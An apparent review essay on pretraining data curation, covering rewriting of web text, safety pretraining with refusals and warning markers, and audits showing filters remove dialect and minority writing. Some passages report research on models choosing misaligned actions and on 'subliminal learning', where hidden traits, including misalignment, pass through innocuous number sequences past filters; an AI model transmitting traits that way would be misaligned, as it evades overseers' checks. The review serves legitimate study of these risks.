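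Rephrasing seems to change more than style. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, training only on rephrased text raised the score from 34.1% to 44.0%. Mixing the originals back in lowered it to 40.6%. Maini and colleagues think Mistral may have corrected misconceptions as it paraphrased, but a model that does this will sometimes introduce errors into correct pages. To check for added information, they measured how similar 1,000 passages were in meaning to their rephrased versions. The similarity was high, but such a measure would hardly detect a single changed fact.

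A paraphrase of the mould page in the style of an encyclopedia would almost certainly drop the insult. A rewriting model that has learned enough chemistry might also add a warning to the bleach tip or leave it out, but one that hasn't would repeat the tip in calm, well-formed prose, and a quality classifier would probably rate that version above the original.

Rewriting also takes a lot of computing. Generating 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 hours of processor time, several times as much as training one of the small models. That is easier to justify for larger models, since the team estimated that training one with 13 billion parameters would take about 30,000 hours, and a developer can reuse the rewritten text.

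Rewriting text takes computing that could instead be used for more training. *RePro* (2025), which trains a model to rewrite web text faithfully, compared these two uses with a pool of 72 billion tokens. The comparison model trained four times on the best 28.8 billion tokens, which took as much computing as rewriting and training together. The model trained with rewritten text did better in all five categories of test. At the size tested, only one billion parameters, the benefit of rewriting therefore did not come merely from using more computing. The rewriting was also up to 2.9 times as fast as the method in *Rephrasing the Web*.

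### From Nemotron-CC to generative curation

Nvidia has used rewriting on a much larger scale. Language models generated 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in its Nemotron-CC dataset, according to *Announcing Nemotron-CC*. According to the company's documentation, its data tools can rewrite low-quality text as prose like Wikipedia's, or turn a document into question-and-answer pairs, a condensed paraphrase or a list of facts.

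An eight-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens from the best part of Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than the same model trained on DCLM's data. The full dataset only matched DCLM on that test but has four times as many distinct tokens of real text, which matters more in a long training run. These gains can't be attributed to rewriting alone, because Su and colleagues also combined several classifiers and relied less on rules of thumb.

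*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both text extraction and filtering with a language model. The developer describes useful training data in ordinary language. The model gets this description and a page's raw HTML, and either turns the page into training text or discards it. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, this produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's.

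The researchers trained models with 157 million, one billion and 2.9 billion parameters on the resulting data. They measured loss in bits per byte, the number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of a text. This loss was up to 12.9% lower than with either of the older pipelines.

Running a large model over the whole web would cost too much, so the team trained a chain of three much smaller models to imitate it. The chain's decisions about which pages to keep matched the large model's 94.6% of the time. The chain's data was better still, lowering the best result for the two larger model sizes by a further 5.3 to 9.1%. The team used the chain to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

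Atlantic-CC's method may be closer to filtering than its name suggests. Small models like the ones it uses mostly classify text, so the dataset probably consists largely of passages selected from pages, with little new prose. The dataset still weakens the complaint that good filters must discard nearly everything. A written description is also easier for outsiders to read and dispute than a classifier's parameters, although the small models that apply it are as opaque as any other classifier. The published comparisons measure how well models predict text. They don't show whether the pages that DCLM would have deleted make a model more toxic or more biased.

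Rewriting could also make private text usable. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) propose using generative models to clean text from services outside the public web, where what people write may contain personal information. This could add text that Common Crawl doesn't reach, but it again raises the question of whether the writers consented.

### Teaching from harmful pages

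In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful text and combined this with labels and added examples. They first had an OpenAI model score a sample of FineWeb pages from 0 (harmless) to 5. For the full collection, they used two cheaper classifiers and gave each page the higher of the two scores, preferring to flag too much rather than too little.

The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 then rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to keep the information and explain what was sensitive about it. It used 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and produced over 100 billion tokens. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. The team also turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

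Under this scheme, the mould page might become a lesson in which a teacher explains how to use vinegar and why it is unfair to call tenants lazy. Ideally the teacher would also warn the class about bleach, but might not.

Finally, the team scattered a warning marker through the unsafe passages, at 5% of token positions. When the finished model writes, a program considers several possible continuations at each step and checks the probability the model assigns to the marker coming after each one. It discards the half with the highest marker probabilities and uses the most likely continuation from the rest.

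The models had 1.7 billion parameters and went through the same instruction and safety training, after which every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then trained each one on school mathematics problems and tested it again. These problems contain nothing harmful, but training on them tends to erode safeguards. Each row of the table after the second adds something to the row above it.

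| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning markers added and used | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that it had not been trained on unsafe text and so hadn't learned how to respond to it. But their filter was very strict and removed even pages with a score of 1. They did not report results for a milder filter that deleted only the worst pages, so the result is evidence against removing every sensitive subject rather than against filtering in general.

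Because each step builds on the last, the table also can't show what the refusals would have achieved without the rewriting. Refusals and moral lessons resemble the material that developers normally use in post-training, so part of the gain may come from giving the model more of that material and giving it earlier. Timing mattered for the markers. After the mathematics training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the team had added the markers only in post-training, compared with about 8% when the markers were there from the start.

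Scores on general tests were similar with and without these additions. The paper is less clear about whether the models became too cautious. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from unnecessary refusals, but the models showed no such loss when tested with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

In a follow-up, Sam and colleagues trained models on safe text first and added the rewritten pages, refusals and warning markers at different points in a run of 600 billion tokens. With ordinary text generation, the models were safest when this material was added after 20% or 60% of the run. When the generation program used the markers to choose continuations, including all the material from the start worked best. Models that got the material earlier also refused fewer harmless requests. The best schedule therefore depends on how people will run the model, which the developer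 of an open-weight model can't control.

An example in *Safety Pretraining* shows how rewriting can lose historical detail. The original page is an archive's entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It records that the victims were Black and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees, and the parent says it is connected to racism and that everyone deserves kindness. The excerpt printed in the paper omits the date, the place and the fact that the victims were Black. The archive's entry is better training text for a model that should learn history.

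Preserving information is also the wrong aim for some subjects. A method for making a virus more contagious would still be dangerous if rewritten as a classroom lecture. For those subjects, O'Brien and colleagues' approach of removing the knowledge makes more sense. A developer can delete text on some subjects and rewrite text on others.

### Adding examples of good behaviour

Tice and colleagues made the most direct comparison between deleting and adding text, using models that had to choose between acceptable and misaligned actions by an AI system. Besides the model given invented documents about badly behaved AI, they trained two others. For one, they used blocklists to remove most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, which they replaced by repeating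 other documents. For the other, they left the web text unchanged and added invented documents in which an AI system faces a difficult choice and acts well. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens and included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The team had written documents to match the questions in the first column but not those in the second.

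| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding text helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding text alone. After the same post-training, and when prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model trained with the added documents still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

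The results in the first column overstate how well the method works. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents for each question, all showing an AI system making the acceptable choice in a similar situation, which comes close to teaching the answers. The second column is better evidence, but its questions have the same two-option format, and a model that picks the right option might not behave well when it has tools and a long task to complete. The added documents also failed to prevent a known problem in which a model later trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes misaligned in general.

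The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when the team added the documents throughout training, and to 47% when they added them only near the end. Late addition needed about a tenth as many documents and worked nearly as well. After post-training, the rate of misaligned choices was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for documents added throughout. A developer could therefore try late addition on an existing base model without repeating all of pretraining.

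This method would leave all three sentences on the mould page and add other pages, such as one in which somebody asks about mixing bleach with vinegar and gets a clear warning. Somebody would first have to notice the dangerous tip, and it is unclear how many warnings would outweigh a tip that appears on thousands of pages.

Adding text is also a suitable way to correct skewed proportions in a collection, such as the earlier 1,000 biographies of engineers, 900 of which are about men. Labels would not change the proportions, and rewriting could change them only by turning some of the men into women, which would make those biographies false. If 800 more biographies of women don't exist, the developer could train the model on each of the existing 100 nine times.

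Developers already adjust how often each kind of text appears in training, though usually to improve test scores. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open Marin project sorted its documents into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures and used the results to estimate how often to draw from each group. Held considers even fairly low-quality documents useful, because much of the input a model receives in use will be messy. Developers could presumably use the same procedure to reduce bias, if they could agree on how to measure it.

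### Errors, hidden traits and a narrower style

A rewriting model can repeat the same mistakes across billions of pages, whereas human writers make many different ones. Maini and colleagues argue in *Rephrasing the Web* that paraphrasing depends less on what the model has memorized than writing an article from scratch, because the facts come from the page. This should reduce errors, but the TruthfulQA result suggests that claims the model learned in its own training still get into the text. The paper also presents generated text as a way to build fairness into the data. Whoever writes the model's instructions would then decide what counts as fair, so Rogers's demand that developers document their choices applies to those instructions too.

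Generated text can also carry traits that no reader would find in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A filter can't catch this because no individual sequence has anything wrong with it.

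The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models begin with the same parameters, a small training step on one model's output moves the other towards the first, whatever the output is about. A model in ordinary pretraining starts from random parameters, so rewritten web text shouldn't affect it in this way. The risk is greater for a developer who continues training an existing model on text that a closely related model generated. Using a rewriting model from an unrelated family would be a sensible precaution, but it wouldn't protect against biases visible in the text itself.

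Gains from generated data may also shrink in longer training runs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, finds that methods that worked in shorter runs did not always help in full pretraining, and gives generated variations on factual text as an example. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and employs Maini, also says that good synthetic data is hard to produce and that making it effective for larger models is even harder. It says its own product, BeyondWeb, overcomes this difficulty.

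The better-documented objection is that rewritten text tends to sound alike. In the *Rephrasing the Web* experiments, models trained only on rephrased text were much worse at predicting philosophy papers and old books than models that also saw the original pages. Mixing in real text fixed much of this, and using several styles of paraphrase helped slightly. But a developer who rewrote pages because they were abusive can't mix the originals back in without restoring the abuse, so the real text has to come from pages that a classifier has judged acceptable.

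Rewriting can also remove the voices of the people Bender and colleagues wanted to hear more from. If a model turns an older woman's blog post about age discrimination into an encyclopedia paragraph, it may keep the facts but lose her way of telling them. Such rewriting can also remove dialect, slang and reclaimed slurs. A count of pages or topics wouldn't reveal the loss, because her post would still be in the collection.

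## Whose writing the filters remove

Researchers can measure what a filter deletes by comparing a collection before and after the filter runs. The fullest comparison is of C4, because its blocklist is public. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and compared the two versions.

### C4's blocklist

The blocklist reduces C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, so it removes about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents average about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

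The list began as a way to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. Many words that would be unwelcome as search suggestions are ordinary in a health article. Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the deleted documents and grouped them by vocabulary. The groups that were largely sexual held only 31% of the documents, and others were about science, medicine, law and politics. The list clearly deleted a lot besides pornography, though not all of the other 69% were necessarily mistakes, since some of those pages may have been hateful.

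The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity term. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "bisexual", were most strongly associated with deletion. In a sample of 50 documents, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, although the sample is very small.

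In the best-known result, the blocklist removed 42% of documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. Bender and colleagues had predicted such losses the same year.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents in African American English and 100,000 in White-aligned English. At these rates the blocklist leaves 580 of the first group and 93,800 of the second, and the first group's share of the collection falls from 0.99% to about 0.61%. For any group this small, the share is multiplied by roughly the ratio of the two survival rates, here 0.58 to 0.938, so the group loses nearly two fifths of its share.

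### How far to trust the dialect labels

Web pages rarely come with information about their authors, and Dodge and colleagues considered guessing it infeasible and ethically questionable. They instead classified the language of each page, using a model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets with known locations. That model combines the tweets with US census data on race and ethnicity to learn which words are associated with which population. It gives the probability that a new document belongs to each of four varieties of English, and Dodge and colleagues assigned the document to the most probable one. "White-aligned" therefore means that a page's words resemble those of tweets linked to white populations, whoever wrote the page.

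A model trained on tweets can make serious errors on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English check texts from C4 that the same model had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability of being in the dialect between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more, so the model was less reliable when it was more confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

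The 42% is therefore a removal rate for a mixed batch, much of which isn't African American English. Suppose 40% of the batch were genuine. If the blocklist deleted 20% of the junk, it would have to have deleted 75% of the genuine text to reach 42% overall. If it deleted 60% of the junk, the rate for genuine text would be only 15%. If it deleted 66% of the junk, the gap with White-aligned English would disappear. A junk removal rate that high is conceivable, because spammers like to mix pornographic search terms with celebrities' names.

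In a second test, Deas and colleagues used a different classifier to look for 17 grammatical constructions, such as "he running" for "he is running", which a list of rappers' names would seldom contain. All 17 became less frequent after the blocklist was applied, which suggests that it removed genuine dialect at least as readily as the junk around it. The exact removal rate remains uncertain, and the counts they made with the tweet-trained model imply 37% instead of 42%.

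By their counts, documents classed as African American English make up 0.07% of C4 with the blocklist and 0.11% without it, so removing the list would leave the dialect almost as scarce. Most of the loss happens before the blocklist is applied, as Bender and colleagues argued. C4's other rules, such as its strict test for English, may cause some of it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists unreliable language identification among the reasons that pipelines lose minority dialects.

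### Whose pages count as high quality

Quality classifiers don't look for offensive words, but they delete far more text than blocklists do. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) was the first careful study of whose writing these classifiers delete. The researchers rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They used each school's address to look up the wealth and education of its neighbourhood.

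Newspapers from richer, better-educated and more urban places got higher scores, but each effect was modest. An increase of one percentage point in the average score went with a doubling of local house prices, a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees, or a 14-point increase in the share of the county's population living in urban areas. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

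Small effects can add up, though. If one school is in an entirely urban county and another is in an entirely rural one, and the urban school's neighbourhood also has 40 percentage points more graduates and houses worth eight times as much, the predicted gap between their articles' scores is about 12 points. Under GPT-3's random cut-off, an article that scores 0.30 has a 0.8% chance of being kept and one that scores 0.42 has a 1.6% chance, so the urban school's article would be about twice as likely to end up in the training data.

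Subject matter had a larger effect than geography. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points. Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether the filter measured quality in any usual sense. It gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores. Its scores for essays from an English proficiency exam depended much more on the exam question than on how well examiners had marked the essay. The filter also ranked Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

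Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this to the wider web in *AboutMe*. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out who ran each site and where, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Five filters scored how closely the page resembled a chosen reference text, four identified English, and one applied rules about things like length and repetition.

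Again, the main effect was on which topics remained. One classifier was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. Keeping only the tenth of pages it scored highest would keep 43% of those by game developers, while deleting only the lowest-scoring tenth would delete 31% of those by home inspectors. When the reference was Wikipedia, sites by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama" were among the most likely to be removed. All five classifiers gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

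Nearly every filter favoured individuals over organizations, even on the same topic, partly because companies' pages are shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had expected the opposite, since organizations can pay editors. Also contrary to expectation, a country's wealth did not predict how its pages scored. Pages from Asia did get low scores from the language filters, which handled foreign names and pages that mix English with another language poorly. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

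These two studies tested filters of GPT-3's generation, which DCLM's experiments later showed were also poor at choosing useful text. It isn't clear that newer filters remove less dialect. Deas and colleagues found that documents classed as African American English make up about 0.03% of FineWeb but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop. Part of that drop is intended, since a page of song lyrics or a list of rappers teaches very little. But Deas and colleagues also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on texts in African American English and mainstream White English, and most were more likely to keep the mainstream White English. The gap was especially clear for social media posts and lyrics.

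### Counting the people a filter removes

More recent audits count mentions of people, which avoids guessing at dialect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, found the names of people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They then ran seven filters, and the table gives the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

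| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
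| Quality classifier, Wikipedia examples | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked examples | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters against harmful text systematically make women scarcer in the data. The effect is fairly consistent in direction but small. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the blocklist. The quality classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages has a much larger effect in the opposite direction, raising women's share to 24.7%.

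Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that this isn't necessarily bad. A developer who removes pornography from the training data will also remove more women than men, because the people named on pornographic pages are mostly women.

Quality filters cannot replace toxicity filters. The quality filter trained on Reddit-linked pages kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that another filter had flagged as harmful.

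### An audit with human judges

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of identity terms and asked people whether they agreed with the filters. The researchers tested C4's blocklist, Hatebase, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. For each group, the percentages below are the share of sentences mentioning it that each filter flagged.

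| Filter | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These rates are much higher than those in the earlier audit because the denominator is different. Stranisci and colleagues computed them only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The blocklist therefore flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people that at least one filter would delete, not 76.8% of all sentences about them.

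Such a figure alone can't establish that a filter treats a group worse. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 sentences about each of two groups. Together, the filters flag 100 sentences about the first group, and the blocklist flags 77 of those. They flag 200 about the second, and the blocklist flags 97 of those. The blocklist's share of flagged sentences is 77% for the first group and 48.5% for the second, yet it deletes more sentences about the second. Other evidence, such as the C4 study's finding on sexual orientation, makes it plausible that the blocklist affects transgender people more, but the audit doesn't establish the size of the gap.

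For the human check, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but because both chose to keep most sentences, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, a value statisticians usually call moderate. Kappa is (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *o* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0.46 implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

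The 500 sentences were not typical either. The researchers included more of those on which the automatic systems disagreed, and a flag from only one system is probably more likely to be wrong. The students were also weighing the harms of keeping and removing text, not just judging whether it was toxic. One of them wanted to keep an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented, but many developers would readily delete it. Some of the filters' mistakes were obvious, however. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence explaining how doctors scrape a little skin off a wart to examine it.

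So 88.5% is probably too high for flagged text in general. Even so, one would expect a high rate of needless deletions when harmful text is rare.

### Whether the fault lies in blocklists

In the second audit, the problem seems at first to lie with one filter, C4's blocklist. It flagged a much larger share of the sentences about transgender people than of those about cisgender people. The two classifiers flagged nearly the same share of each, and Hatebase, whose slurs mostly target other groups, flagged a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people. If all the filters removed the same people's writing, their rates should have risen together. The filters also differed on sentences mentioning Central America, where the blocklist flagged 99.3% and the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%.

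The second audit's similar rates for men and women, 23.5% and 25.5%, don't clear Dolma's classifier of bias, because the denominator is again only the flagged sentences. In the first audit, which counted all mentions of named people, the classifier removed Western women three times as often as Western men.

There is also direct evidence that toxicity classifiers learn bias from the people who label their examples. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), summarized by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found that signs of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used collections of tweets. Models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in the dialect offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers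 told them which dialect it was probably in. Part of the bias therefore came from how annotators had read the tweets. A classifier trained on such labels will reproduce the misreading however well it is built, and adding more labels of the same kind won't correct it.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found the same pattern in all five. Later work by Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. Most of this research is about tweets, while Dolma's classifier learned from other online comments, so the bias may be larger or smaller when developers filter web pages.

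Classifiers also have trouble with reclaimed slurs, the problem that Bender and colleagues raised about blocklists. Sabadin and colleagues describe HateCheck, a 2021 test suite that pairs hateful and harmless sentences that share an offensive word. One harmless sentence is "We fought hard for queer rights." Four models, two of them commercial moderation services, correctly classified only 18 to 40% of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but they were almost perfect on harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained plenty of friendly sentences with swear words but few with slurs.

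Sabadin and colleagues then tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual moderation models, in 11 languages. They measured how well each system ranked harmful sentences above harmless lookalikes, and compared the results with a single native speaker's judgments of the same sentences. The systems did worse than the native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but stayed close to chance on Arabic and on Hindi written in Latin letters. These are moderation systems rather than pretraining filters, but the task is the same.

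Blocklists perform worst, so dropping them would fix the most obvious mistakes. But classifiers also make uneven errors, and these differ so much between classifiers that a developer has to measure them for each one. The Pile's profanity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier removed in the first audit.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of filtering can accept nearly all of this. Dodge and colleagues advise only against blocklists, so a developer can follow their advice and still filter in other ways. In the first audit, the auditors set Perspective API to flag only text that scored at least 0.8. It removed about one mention in 900, with almost no difference between groups. A filter that removes so little can't exclude many people's writing, although it may not catch much harmful text either.

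Some of the deleted text may also be no loss. Lucy and colleagues point out that people may prefer to be left out of training data, for instance because nobody asked for their consent. The native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues thought more than a quarter of the African American English texts in C4 might be inappropriate for a model to produce. Some of the texts resembling the dialect were posts by companies' social media accounts. The speakers agreed little on which texts were inappropriate, however, so it would be hard to turn their judgments into a rule.

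Researchers have tried to reduce the remaining bias by repairing the classifiers. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) reviews several methods. One reduces the influence of word pairs that correlate with a label in the training data. It lowered the bias against tweets in African American English for models trained on two datasets, though the researchers tested it only for racial bias. Another uses GPT-3 to convert tweets from African American English to White-aligned English, then uses the results to correct the labels. A third is to tell annotators about dialect, as Sap and colleagues did, but this is tricky to do well, according to the survey.

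All these methods require texts labeled by dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, a 2020 paper on training a less biased classifier, reports that no dataset had labels for both toxicity and African American English. The paper therefore took its dialect labels from the same tweet-based model that Dodge and colleagues used. That model was at least designed for tweets, but a developer who used it to debias a filter for web pages would get wrong labels for most of the pages it picks out.

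Developers can't fix the problem simply by making a filter more lenient. Sabadin and colleagues note that lowering a system's sensitivity to avoid flagging a dialect also lets through more of the abuse aimed at its speakers. A separate threshold for each dialect would avoid that, but the filter would again have to recognize the dialect.

Human review is the other remedy. In the 2026 version of their paper, Stranisci and Hardmeier suggest using filters to guide the people who curate the data, instead of letting filters delete text automatically. C4's blocklist removed 30 million documents, too many for people to read, but reviewing a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the share removed by mistake to within about five percentage points. The Turkish developers found news and recipes among their rejected pages through a similar review.

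A random sample is much less useful for checking whether a filter removes a small group's writing. Deas and colleagues found that only about one in 180 of the blocklist's deletions was classed as African American English, so a sample of 400 deletions would contain two or three. Reviewers would need a far larger sample or a reliable way to find pages in the dialect. It may be better to run the filter first on writing whose origin is already known, as Gururangan and colleagues did with school newspapers, and to ask speakers of the dialect to read what it rejects.

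## Whether filtering makes models less toxic and less biased

Filtering out some groups' writing might be worth it if models trained on the remaining text behaved much better. That depends on how much harmful text the usual filters leave in, and on whether training on cleaner data changes how an otherwise identical model behaves.

### How much harmful text survives

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, made an early estimate of how much hate speech Common Crawl contains. They took a random 1% of the files from the late 2020 crawl, filtered them by language, and checked the remaining 5.8 million pages in three ways. A language model trained on social media posts flagged 5.2% of the pages. A simpler classifier trained on forums and tweets flagged 4.0%. A word search found at least three terms from Hatebase on 6.4%.

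These rates agree fairly well, but the word search's rate depends heavily on how many listed terms a page must contain to be flagged. The search would have flagged 17.8% of pages if it had required one term, and 1.2% if it had required ten. The methods also picked out different pages. The classifier trained on forums found debates about racial supremacy, while many of the pages the language model flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

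Luccioni and Viviano then sorted these pages into thirds with a quality filter like CCNet's. In the best third, 0.42% of pages had at least three sexual terms, compared with 1.36% in the whole sample. The share with hate speech hardly changed. The word search flagged 6.2% of the best third, and the language model flagged 5.8%, slightly more than in the whole sample. A filter of this kind is unlikely to remove a racist essay if it is grammatical.

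*Towards Safer Pretraining*, a newer audit, covers datasets that developers had already filtered. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They instructed it to separate toxic pages, which promote or assist something harmful, from "topical" ones, which only discuss it. For example, a guide to preventing suicide is topical, but a page that romanticizes suicide is toxic.

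| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: disinformation and other ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-harm, including extreme dieting | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Any toxic content | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

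FineWeb's pipeline cuts the share of sexual pages by more than half, but its overall toxic share is almost the same as the raw crawl's. This is probably largely because quality rules delete many shopping pages and spam, so the toxic pages that pass them make up a larger share of what remains. If toxic pages are of average length, the toxic 3.9% of FineWeb is about 585 billion tokens, about 18 times what the example filter with a 0.21% residue would leave in a collection of that size.

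On 491 pages that two experts also labelled, 87% of the pages GPT-4 Omni called toxic were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic ones. It did worse on hate and violence, where it confused news reports of hateful statements with endorsements. The researchers chose these pages to include plenty of harmful and borderline material, so the test doesn't measure how often the model mislabels ordinary pages. Because toxic pages are so rare, even a small error rate on harmless pages would noticeably inflate the totals.

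The earlier of the two audits found hate on 4 to 6% of pages in raw Common Crawl, while the later one found it on 0.2%. The crawls are from different years, but most of the gap must come from what the researchers counted. Luccioni and Viviano applied tools designed for short posts to whole web pages, and a long page has many chances to trigger them. Mendu and colleagues counted only pages that seemed to promote hatred. A figure such as "2% toxic" therefore means little without the definition of toxic that was used.

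Image datasets have a similar problem. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane and colleagues compared the captions in two collections of web images and found a higher rate of hateful text in the larger one.

These counts don't measure how the harmful text affects a model. Mendu and colleagues took 10,376 passages from their pages and had six existing base models continue them. About 27% of the continuations were toxic, rising to 76% when the passage was already toxic. But they left training models on filtered data for future work.

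### Models trained on filtered text

In the most careful early experiment, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). They deleted every document that scored above a threshold of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest.

All of these thresholds are strict, since Perspective scores only 0.6% of C4 documents at 0.5 or more. The mildest threshold removed 15% of the documents, so at least 24 out of 25 removed documents scored below 0.5, which means Perspective rated them more likely harmless than toxic.

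To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model write 25 short continuations of every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5. In the last row, the model trained on all of C4 writes up to four versions of each continuation, and a separate classifier picks an acceptable one.

| Model | Documents kept | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
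|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
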